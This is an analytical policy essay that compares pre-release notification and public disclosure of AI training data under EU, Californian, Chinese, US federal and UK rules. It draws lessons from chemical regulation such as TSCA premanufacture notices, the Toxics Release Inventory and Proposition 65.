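The AI Act contains a notification duty, but it is based on computing power rather than training data. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it. Developers book computing power well in advance, so the two-week period will often start before training has finished.

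The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The article does not require a description of the training data. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Once a provider has sent its notice, it can release the model without waiting for a reply.

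Computing power plays much the same role here as tonnage does in REACH. It is easy to measure, it correlates with the risks that concern regulators, and it determines which companies have extra duties. It also shares tonnage's weakness, because a developer that trained a small model on an unusually hazardous dataset could stay far below the threshold.

Signatories to the code of practice must also send the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before they put a model above the threshold on the market, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI code*. The report covers the model, its systemic risks, the measures taken against them, and the reasons for going ahead. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), it must describe, at a high level, the model's training method and data, and how these differ from those of the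 company's earlier models. A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days after release if it supplies an interim report at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The code also treats filtering the training data as a possible safety measure. A developer that relied on filtering to keep knowledge about weapons out of its model would therefore have reason to describe the filter to the AI Office, even though the public summary has no required field for it. The report is the most safety-relevant information that EU law brings to a regulator around the time of release, but it contains little about the training data, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale. Joining the code is voluntary, although providers that do not join must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

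### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce risks, issue fines, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. On its help site for the act, the Commission described talks with providers as its first choice and said it would use these powers where talks were not enough.

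The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, such as how they prevent model theft. The Commission did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations.

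If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for failing to respond. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Article 91 of the act, which gives the office the power to make these requests, covers technical documentation and model reports as well as the public summaries. The office could in principle use it to create something like a premanufacture notice by requesting the Annex XI file for every major model shortly before release, but it has not announced any such practice.

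By late November 2026, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond requesting information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers say about themselves.

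The Commission is also drafting procedural rules for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. A long limitation period suits a system that relies on checks after release, because problems with a summary may take years to emerge.

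Calls for more disclosure about training data have come mainly from people concerned with copyright. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling the existing rules insufficient to deal with unlicensed use of protected works. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the AI Office would assess whether summaries conform to the template. It also promised to explore additional ways for rights-holders to get the information they need to license their work and enforce their rights.

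### California's AB 2013

California has the main American law on training data. AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and has no threshold for size or computing power, so a two-person start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. The text in the State of California's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires the developer to post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets with 12 items:

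1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range
4. the types of data points, meaning the labels used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
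7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the 12 items begin with "whether", and a developer could answer most of those with one word. For a large language model, the answers on copyright and personal information will nearly always be yes, so readers will learn little from them. The second and ninth items could reveal more, because they concern the developer's reasons for choosing and processing its data. But the law does not define "high-level", as Conventus Law points out, and it has no provisions on trade secrets. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court.

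The developer must post the documentation before making a new or substantially modified system available to Californians. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The law sets no minimum interval, so a developer could post the documentation immediately before launch. Systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft are exempt, as are those made for national defence and available only to federal bodies.

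AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency or set a penalty. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over any "unlawful" business practice, including breaches of other statutes. The state attorney general and local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and can win an injunction or the return of their money but not damages. A copyright owner might find it hard to show such a loss from missing documentation. Any fine would depend on how a court counted violations, since one missing document might count as a single violation or as one for every Californian who used the system.

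### China's filing before launch

China's rules combine disclosure to a regulator with a check before launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service could shape public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice this includes most public chatbots, and companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch. The measures also require companies to use lawfully obtained training data and, during an inspection, to explain the data's sources, scale, types and labelling rules.

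TC260-003, a technical standard issued in 2024, set numerical tests for training data. Before collecting from a source, the company had to sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful. People then had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% had to pass. A national standard with similar aims replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

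These tests show that a regulator can set a pass mark for a dataset, much as REACH sets a minimum list of studies. But they would be a poor model for judging dangerous capabilities. Much of what the Chinese standard treats as harmful is political speech, and accurate chemistry textbooks could pass every test while teaching a model a good deal about explosives. The filing system is also closer to approval than notification, since a company cannot treat the regulator's silence as permission.

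### Notices to the US Copyright Office

The American bills most like a premanufacture notice come from copyright policy. In April 2024, then-Representative Adam Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. It would have required anyone who built a training dataset for a generative AI system to send the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office, a summary of the copyrighted works in the dataset at least 30 days before the system reached consumers. Failing to file would have carried a civil penalty of at least $5,000. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

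In February 2026, Schiff, now a senator, and the Republican John Curtis introduced a successor, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or CLEAR Act. It keeps the 30-day period and the public database of notices. It also covers commercial use inside a company, so a developer would have to file even if it never released the model. The EU summary and AB 2013 apply only once a developer offers a model to others.

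The developer must summarise "each copyrighted work" in the dataset and give a web address if the dataset is public. The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and certain older sound recordings, so the notice could omit most web pages, personal data and synthetic data. But if a training set contained 300,000 registered books, the developer might have to write 300,000 entries, whereas it could summarise the whole collection on the EU form. The Register would have to issue regulations within 180 days of the law taking effect, specifying how much a "sufficiently detailed" entry must contain.

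The Copyright Office would receive the notice, but the bill would not require the office to assess the notice or allow it to delay a release. Copyright owners would enforce the requirement and could sue a developer that failed to file. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million a year, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. The court could also order the developer to stop using the work. This may be the bigger threat, because a developer cannot easily remove one book from a finished model, but filing the notice would end the order.

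AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists only the bill's introduction. The bill then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Other bills would have developers disclose training data when copyright owners request it. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let an owner who suspects that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for the training records. California's AB 412, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they used and answer owners' requests about them. The Assembly passed it in 2025, and the Senate held it over to the 2026 session. Both bills would give an owner more specific information than the EU summary does, but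 only about that owner's works and usually after release.

Bills introduced in New York and Washington State in 2025 follow AB 2013 more closely. New York's Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act and Washington's HB 1168 would require developers to post a summary of their datasets online, but neither would require them to file with a state agency before release. Washington's legislature ended its 2025 session without passing HB 1168.

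### The UK and researchers' proposals

In 2025, the UK House of Lords voted several times to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to require AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The peer Beeban Kidron proposed the amendments. The government opposed them and the House of Commons removed them. The final act, passed in June, puts no disclosure duty on developers, but it required the government to report within nine months on copyright and AI, including on how developers should disclose their use of protected works.

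Researchers have been more willing than legislators to connect training data with safety. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes mandatory dataset reporting for developers and for the vendors who sell them data. Vendors' reports would help an authority check developers' accounts. They would also cover specialised datasets, which developers often buy from outside firms and can describe in only general terms on the EU form. The paper also proposes filtering malicious content and checking who buys data.

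The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose is closer to REACH, because developers would have to file before deployment. Neither proposal has become law anywhere.

### How the duties compare

A training-data duty is full pre-release notification only if an authority receives a description of the data before release and is responsible for assessing it. Only China's filing clearly meets this test. The EU model report comes close, but its description of the data is brief and can arrive after release. An authority reviews the EU's computing-power notice, but the notice contains nothing about data. The CLEAR Act would require a detailed notice, but the office receiving it would have no duty to assess it.

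| Duty | Recipient | Timing | Detail on training data | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office or national authorities | On request | Sources, selection, cleaning, number of data points | If the authority requests the file | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU public summary | Public | By the day of EU release | Broad categories, large public datasets, main scraped sites | AI Office may check the form | Same |
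| EU systemic-risk notice | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or learning it will be met | None | Commission decides whether the model poses systemic risk | Same |
| EU code's model report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | High-level description | AI Office may follow up | Same, if the provider breaches the act |
| California AB 2013 | Public | Before release | 12 items, at a high level | None | None named; probably up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |
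| China's filing | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch | Sources and results of content checks | Yes | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| 2024 disclosure bill (lapsed) | Register of Copyrights, then public | 30 days before release | Summary of copyrighted works | None | At least $5,000 |
| CLEAR Act (proposed) | Register of Copyrights, then public | 30 days before release or commercial use | Summary of each registered work | None | At least $5,000 per failure, up to $2.5 million a year; injunction |
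| California AB 412 (proposed) | Copyright owners | On request | Whether the developer used the owner's works | None | Lawsuit by the owner |
| New York and Washington bills (proposed) | Public | By release | Similar to AB 2013 | None | Differs between the bills |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry (proposed) | National registry | Before deployment | Amount, type and provenance | No licensing decision | Percentage of annual turnover |

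## The case for notifying a regulator before release

Supporters of pre-release notification differ on how much the law should require. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers report their datasets to a government auditor. McKernon and colleagues propose a confidential national registry without licensing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, goes furthest. It recommends that regulators receive notice of large training runs, require documentation of datasets and approve each model before sale, much as the FDA does with high-risk medical devices.

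Supporters of notification before release make broadly the same argument. Only the developer knows what went into a model, and a regulator can receive information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. A regulator that has this information before release can set conditions while the developer can still meet them at little expense. The filings also create a record that officials can search if someone discovers a hazard years later.

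### What only the developer knows

Governments learned what ChatGPT could do at the same time as everyone else, and schools and universities had to rethink their assessments afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses this example to argue that regulators need information from the early stages of development, including which data the developers train on.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that data reports would fill gaps left by the two main approaches to overseeing advanced AI. Governments that track computing power know how large a training run is, but not what the model learned from it. Testers examine the model only after training, and may miss capabilities they did not think to look for. They could learn from a dataset report, for example, that a developer had bought a large collection of virology protocols. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that some capabilities do not trace back to particular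 training examples.

Outsiders cannot see training datasets or some other parts of AI development. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models.

Data could also determine which developers have to report. McKernon and colleagues suggest a general threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but only 10²³ for models trained primarily on data from high-risk areas such as biological sequences, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The lower threshold is a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it could cover a small model trained on hazardous material. But the regulator would depend on the developer to admit that its data fell into one of these areas. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that data is easier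 to hide than computing power because it fits on hard drives and needs no data centre.

### What a regulator can receive in confidence

Some of the information most useful to a regulator would also be useful to criminals. McKernon and colleagues cite data-centre locations, the identities of people with access to a model and its training data, and test results that could show a malicious user how to obtain a dangerous capability. They would let only approved officials read the registry. The public could check only whether a developer had registered a model.

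Hausenloy and colleagues propose a scheme that depends on this kind of confidentiality. People who write hazardous documents would insert a unique string of characters, called a canary token, and register it with the authority. The authority would privately tell developers which strings to look for, and developers would have to remove any document containing one from their training data. If the list of strings were public, anyone could use it to search for the most dangerous documents online.

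In principle, a regulator that keeps submissions confidential can ask for more detail than a public summary could contain. The registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues makes only limited use of this. Their summary lists the provenance of training data among the registry's contents, but their detailed recommendation asks only for the data's amount and type, with developers ticking categories such as text, images, genetic data or the toxicity of chemicals. They leave out sources, at least initially, because they expect AI companies to resist. An official reading an entry would therefore learn less about sources than the public can learn from the EU summary.

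Secret rules can also harm competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, criticises the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models. The companies that have read it are mainly large ones, and the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A regulator can avoid this problem by publishing its rules, and it can still keep filings confidential. EPA publishes its rules and its findings on new chemicals while withholding companies' trade secrets.

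### Conditions before release

A company can usually change a plan more cheaply than a finished product. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* reports that companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016, but only 14,206 notices that production had begun. Many of the chemicals were still commercial prospects when EPA reviewed them, and adding a filter to a plant costs little before it is built.

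A developer that is ready to release an AI model has already paid for the training, so an order to leave out a dataset could mean training the model again. Conditions on the release itself are cheaper. The regulator could ask the developer to limit access to vetted customers, block certain kinds of answer or keep the weights private. Notice matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer of a closed model can still cut off access if a problem emerges.

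The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes earlier notice, with reports before and during training as well as at release. McKernon and colleagues considered early registration and decided against it for now. At that stage, developers cannot report a model's capabilities or its final computing use, and they never release many of the models they experiment with. A regulator therefore has to choose between an early notice full of guesses and an accurate one that arrives after the developer has paid the largest costs.

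### What EPA's decisions show

EPA's decisions are the best available evidence on whether advance notice leads to useful conditions. The agency completed 2,267 reviews between June 2016 and 1 April 2025.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA allowed the chemical without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| EPA allowed it with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| EPA prohibited it or blocked it until the company supplied data | 23 | 1% |
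| The company withdrew the notice | 466 | 21% |

Review often changes the terms on which a chemical is sold. EPA restricted more than half of the chemicals it decided on, not counting withdrawn notices. Over the next four months, it completed another 54 notices, restricting 35 of the chemicals and blocking none.

However, notice alone did not produce these results. Companies filed much the same notice before 2016, but EPA did not have to reach a finding, and it issued only 1,729 consent orders on the 40,151 notices it received, or about 4%. An AI law that required notice but not a finding would be more likely to repeat that earlier record.

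The figures do not show whether the restrictions prevented any harm. A requirement to wear gloves counts the same whether the chemical would have poisoned workers or turned out to be harmless, and nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had sold the same chemicals without restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that environmental groups accused the first Trump administration of rubber-stamping new chemicals. In the same article, an EPA official defends the agency's analyses as timely and protective. The outcome counts cannot settle this dispute, since a lenient agency and an agency reviewing safer chemicals would both approve many chemicals without restrictions.

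A high rate of restrictions does not prove that reviews are careful either. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts only 13 findings in 2026 that a chemical or microorganism was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, EPA found that the product might present such a risk. When nearly every product receives the same finding, customers learn little from it about which ones are dangerous.

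The withdrawals are even harder to interpret. Review kept 22% of the notified chemicals off the market if every company that withdrew did so because EPA was about to block its chemical, and 1% if none did. Before 2016, EPA counted 2,082 notices as "withdrawn in face of action", which suggests that pressure from the agency was often the reason. It now labels them only "withdrawn". More than a quarter of the 466 withdrawals came in fiscal year 2017, the first full year under the amended law. Some companies may have withdrawn because a customer lost interest or because they were tired of waiting. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counts 416 of 453 pending notices as past the 90-day deadline.

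### A record to search later

A regulator that sees nothing wrong with a notice can still consult it later. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the FDA requires manufacturers to document development partly so that investigators can trace a problem during a recall. McKernon and colleagues suggest linking a registry to a database of AI incidents, so that officials could match each incident to a model.

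GenX chemicals show how notifying a regulator before release can work. They belong to PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals. DuPont notified EPA of them in 2008, and EPA's 2009 consent order required the company to capture 99% of its releases to air and water and to do more animal tests. Chemists later found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, downstream of the company's plant, and in 2017 a local newspaper reported that it was in Wilmington's drinking water.

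The filings made the contamination easier to investigate, though they did not reveal it. EPA already knew what the chemical was, which company made it and what conditions the company had accepted. It also had the company's animal studies, which provided most of the evidence EPA later used to assess a safe dose. Without the notice and the order, EPA would have had to start gathering much of this information in 2017.

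The case also shows how a record can mislead. Chemours, which had taken over the plant from DuPont, said that the GenX in the river was a by-product of a different process that had been running since about 1980. The 2009 order did not cover that process. Similarly, a registry of AI training data could miss material that reached a model through text generated by an earlier model, even if the developer reported every dataset it used directly.

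EPA has also used its files to find a whole class of products. In 2021, after becoming much more concerned about PFAS, it identified about 600 low-volume exemptions it had granted for these chemicals and asked the companies to give them up voluntarily. It could identify them because each application included the chemical's structure. It had no comparable record of past production, so in 2023 it issued a rule requiring companies to report how much of each PFAS they had made since 2011. In late 2025 it proposed exemptions from that rule, partly because companies may no longer have the information.

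AI regulators may have to run similar searches. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images, contained links to child sexual abuse material. Outsiders could identify Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, as one of the affected models because its developers had disclosed training it on LAION data. They could not check models whose developers kept their sources private. A regulator with a registry could have checked those models too, but only if the entries named datasets. A search using the tick-box categories that McKernon and colleagues propose would have returned every model trained on images.

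### Notice without the power to act

Critics can accept all these benefits and still object that a regulator who can read a notice but not act on it is only collecting paperwork. The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 is open to this objection. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives US agencies early access to advanced models for up to 30 days, but companies take part voluntarily and the agencies cannot approve or block a release.

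McKernon and colleagues accept that a registry may not be accurate or useful unless developers face consequences. But they propose fines and purchasing rules only for developers who fail to register, not for those who release a dangerous model. Under their proposal alone, a developer could register a model, report alarming test results and release the model the next day. They defend this by arguing that safety standards for AI are still too immature to support licensing. Governments could use the registry to learn what rules they need, and add them later.

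The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that the power to stop a sale also improves the information a regulator receives, because it gives developers a much stronger incentive to supply adequate evidence of safety. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains how this works for drugs. The FDA usually demands more evidence than a company would want for its own purposes, so companies run more experiments. Drug companies also make most of their profits from new drugs and will need the agency's approval again, which gives them a reason to behave well each time. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would have at least as much reason to protect their standing with a regulator.

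Carpenter doubts that the FDA's system would transfer easily to AI. Drug reviewers have a clearly defined product and a familiar list of possible harms, such as liver damage, whose likelihood they can estimate from trials. Reviewers of advanced AI models have neither. In *An FDA for AI?*, the published version of this work, Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA's approach would work badly for these models.

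Other opponents worry about how a government would use the power. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared the requirement to drug approval. The White House later appeared to soften this position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that politicians disliked, and that this risk is especially high for a product that can create speech.

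This risk remains even if the law omits the power. The June order disclaims any licensing system, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis. A statute that specified when a regulator could intervene, and on what evidence, would give companies more protection than they have now.

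The amended TSCA offers a model for such a statute. EPA can restrict a chemical for lack of information and lift the restriction when the company supplies the missing data. An AI regulator with the same power could limit a release to vetted customers until the developer had searched its training data for, say, instructions on growing pathogens. A developer that filed an almost empty notice would face restrictions because of the missing information.

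## The case for public disclosure

Supporters of public disclosure doubt that a single agency will make good use of a confidential filing. The agency may have too few staff to read the filings, and its leaders may grow close to the companies they supervise. If developers publish the information, the people a model affects can examine it themselves and act without waiting for the agency. California's voters reasoned this way in 1986, when they passed Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals. *AB 2577* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials, quotes the initiative's complaint that state agencies "have failed to provide them with adequate protection".

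### What outsiders would do with the information

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) draw on Mozilla-supported research in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They argue that without disclosure, rights-holders can't tell whether AI companies respect their wishes, privacy watchdogs can't tell whether a model learned from sensitive data, and researchers struggle to study the data.

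Copyright owners have the most immediate use for the information. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) counts more than 40 pending lawsuits against AI companies. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book can try to make the model recite it, but a model can learn from a text without reproducing it. A list of the books in the training data would show whether the developer used hers. People also need this information to exercise their privacy rights. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* points out that people can't ask a developer to remove their data unless they know what the developer collected.

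Businesses that buy AI tools also have an interest in disclosure. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare California's AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and note that companies using AI to screen job applicants cannot judge their legal exposure without some knowledge of the training data. Both work for a legal nonprofit that filed a brief, joined by 18 other organisations, defending the law against xAI's challenge. They also cite the abuse images in LAION-5B, which the public knows about because outside researchers could inspect the dataset.

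Developers could clearly publish more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* notes that OpenAI disclosed the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but published nothing comparable for GPT-4. It is less clear whether publication would change what developers do, and the best evidence comes from two American chemical laws from 1986.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

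Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) after a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India (The Regulatory Review, *Toxics Release Inventory*, 2012). Factories with ten or more full-time employees must report each year how much they release of each listed substance that they make or use above a set amount. EPA publishes the figures for each plant, but the law does not limit the releases. By 2006 the inventory covered more than 23,000 facilities and 650 chemicals (Bazilchuk, *TRI*, 2006).

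Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and EPA praised the programme as one of the country's most cost-effective tools. But nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the fall.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, used data on individual petroleum refineries to look for reasons other than disclosure that they had become much cleaner. Their toxic releases to air closely followed their emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which the government already regulated conventionally. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic substances. Bui concludes that disclosure may have contributed, but that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation.

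Bui also questions the theory that investors punished polluters. Earlier studies had found that the share prices of heavy polluters dropped when EPA published the figures. Those studies treated each company's drop as a separate event, although EPA released all the figures on the same day. After correction for this, the drop for oil companies was no longer statistically significant. Bui thinks disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the figures to tighten their own rules.

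The total weight of releases can also fall without a matching fall in harm. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states circulated TRI data for their own plants, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to health hardly changed. A factory can lower its reported total by cutting a heavy, mildly toxic solvent while still releasing small amounts of a far more toxic chemical.

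### Telling the regulator and telling everyone

A later American reporting rule allows a closer comparison of notification with publication. From 2010, EPA required most facilities that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to measure and report their emissions. It did not publish the first year's figures until January 2012, so for a time only the regulator had them.

Tomar (2022), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these facilities with similar ones in Canada, which had been disclosing their emissions for longer. The American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% after their data were published. Tomar found no significant fall while the facilities reported only to EPA, but this second finding is less certain because he had to estimate pre-rule emissions with a statistical model.

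Tomar favours the explanation that managers could finally compare their plants with their competitors'. Facilities that ranked badly in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012, once the ranking was visible. Rankings from the 2011 figures, which became public a year later, did not help predict the 2012 cuts. Emissions also fell further in states whose senators supported climate legislation, which suggests that some companies were trying to get ahead of new laws. Tomar found no clear evidence of pressure from customers or the general public.

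This is the best evidence that publication can achieve something a confidential filing does not. But the numbers published in that case were precise and comparable, and AI developers publish very few like that. Two developers that have both ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" can't usefully compare themselves, but they might be able to if each had to publish, say, the share of its text that it had licensed.

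Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) found that, under the greenhouse gas rule, companies cut emission rates at their plants above the reporting threshold but raised them by 25% to 60% at their plants below it. Developers could similarly stay below the EU form's 3% threshold for naming public datasets by using many small datasets instead of a few large ones.

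### Proposition 65

Proposition 65 requires California to publish a list of chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries. A year after the state lists a chemical, businesses must warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of it, usually with a label or a sign. If a business fails to warn people, anyone may sue it after giving 60 days' notice, unless public prosecutors have already taken up the case. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

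Many California shoppers ignore the warnings because they are so common, but manufacturers respond to them. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on 32 interviews with business leaders. Of these, 78% said the law had prompted companies to reformulate products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. Companies said they would rather remove a chemical than label a product as a cause of cancer. Among the manufacturers, 81% said they used the law's list of chemicals to decide which ones to avoid when formulating products or buying raw materials.

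Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies are harder to interpret. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) covers 37 chemicals in blood and urine samples from a national health survey. Levels generally fell over time, whether or not California had listed the chemical. For chemicals listed during the survey period, levels did not fall significantly more in California than elsewhere.

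Knox and colleagues think this is because manufacturers reformulate for the whole country, which fits what the business leaders said. But the same pattern would appear if national concern about a chemical had caused both the listing and the fall. At least one large fall was not caused by a listing, since the median level of PFOS, one of the PFAS chemicals, dropped by 77% before California listed it in 2017.

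The clearest result suggests that companies may replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. The median level of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, fell by 15% after it was listed, while the level of its unlisted relative bisphenol S rose by 20%. An AI developer could make a similar switch by dropping a controversial source and training on text generated by an older model that had been trained on that source.

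Most of the favourable research on Proposition 65 comes from people with some connection to the law. In *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, Polsky and Schwarzman (2020) argue that the law prompted direct restrictions on toxic metals in jewellery and phthalates in toys. They say they deliberately left out the law's drawbacks, and Polsky used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for the state. Payments from Proposition 65 settlements helped fund the study of blood and urine samples.

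Critics emphasise the cost. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), from California's chamber of commerce, counts more than 1,300 settlements in 2024, worth about $101 million, and describes many of the lawsuits as shakedowns. Even the state's attorney general wants courts to scrutinise settlements more closely. In one 2024 case, over the attorney general's objection, a court approved a settlement that let a company's product contain more mercury without a warning.

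### Why disclosure often changes little

Proposition 65 warnings embarrass companies, and private plaintiffs can easily enforce the law. Training-data laws lack both advantages. Developers won't be embarrassed to disclose under AB 2013 that their training data includes copyrighted or personal material, because nearly all of them will disclose the same thing.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, use the term "impact gap" for the distance between publishing information and changing behaviour. They give three reasons to expect one for AI. Readers may not understand the information, as with the 50 disclosure forms for American federal home loans, which overwhelm borrowers without stopping predatory lending. Customers may have no better product to switch to, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. And developers may comply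 in ways that defeat the purpose, for example by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. Similarly, when American law began requiring food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk than leaving it out.

Disclosure has had these problems in other fields too. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who find that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws produce. Shen and colleagues also cite Fung, Graham and Weil, who studied 18 transparency policies and concluded that disclosure works only when readers change their behaviour and companies respond to that change.

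Orr's objection is different and would apply even if every developer published a complete list of its datasets. A list shows what a developer included but not why, so people who object cannot challenge the reasoning. Dataset creators make many of their decisions by trial and error, but the documentation they write afterwards presents the process as a tidy sequence. A rights-holder or minority community reading it would not learn that the developer had considered another filter, or why it chose the one that removed their work.

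Orr's argument is a reason to ask for better disclosure, and it applies equally to a confidential notice that lists only sources. The EU's technical file comes closer to what Orr wants, but the public cannot read it.

### Who reads disclosures

Supporters reply that disclosure does not depend on ordinary people reading it. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics, nonprofits and private litigants, who can interpret the information for everyone else.

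Experience with chemicals mostly supports public disclosure. Bazilchuk describes firefighters using Toxics Release Inventory data to find likely contamination after Hurricane Katrina, investment firms using it to assess companies, and the tax authority using it to collect a pollution tax. About 40 private enforcers filed 5,398 notices under California's Proposition 65 in 2024, according to the National Law Review. Green Seal, which certifies cleaning products, bars chemicals on the Proposition 65 list from the products it approves.

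Publication also informs government bodies that have no power to demand a filing. Sachs (2009) predicted in *Jumping the Pond* that safety data published under REACH would fill gaps in what American regulators knew and build support for reforming TSCA. Similarly, a California prosecutor can read a summary that a developer publishes to satisfy the EU, but would not have access to a confidential file in Brussels.

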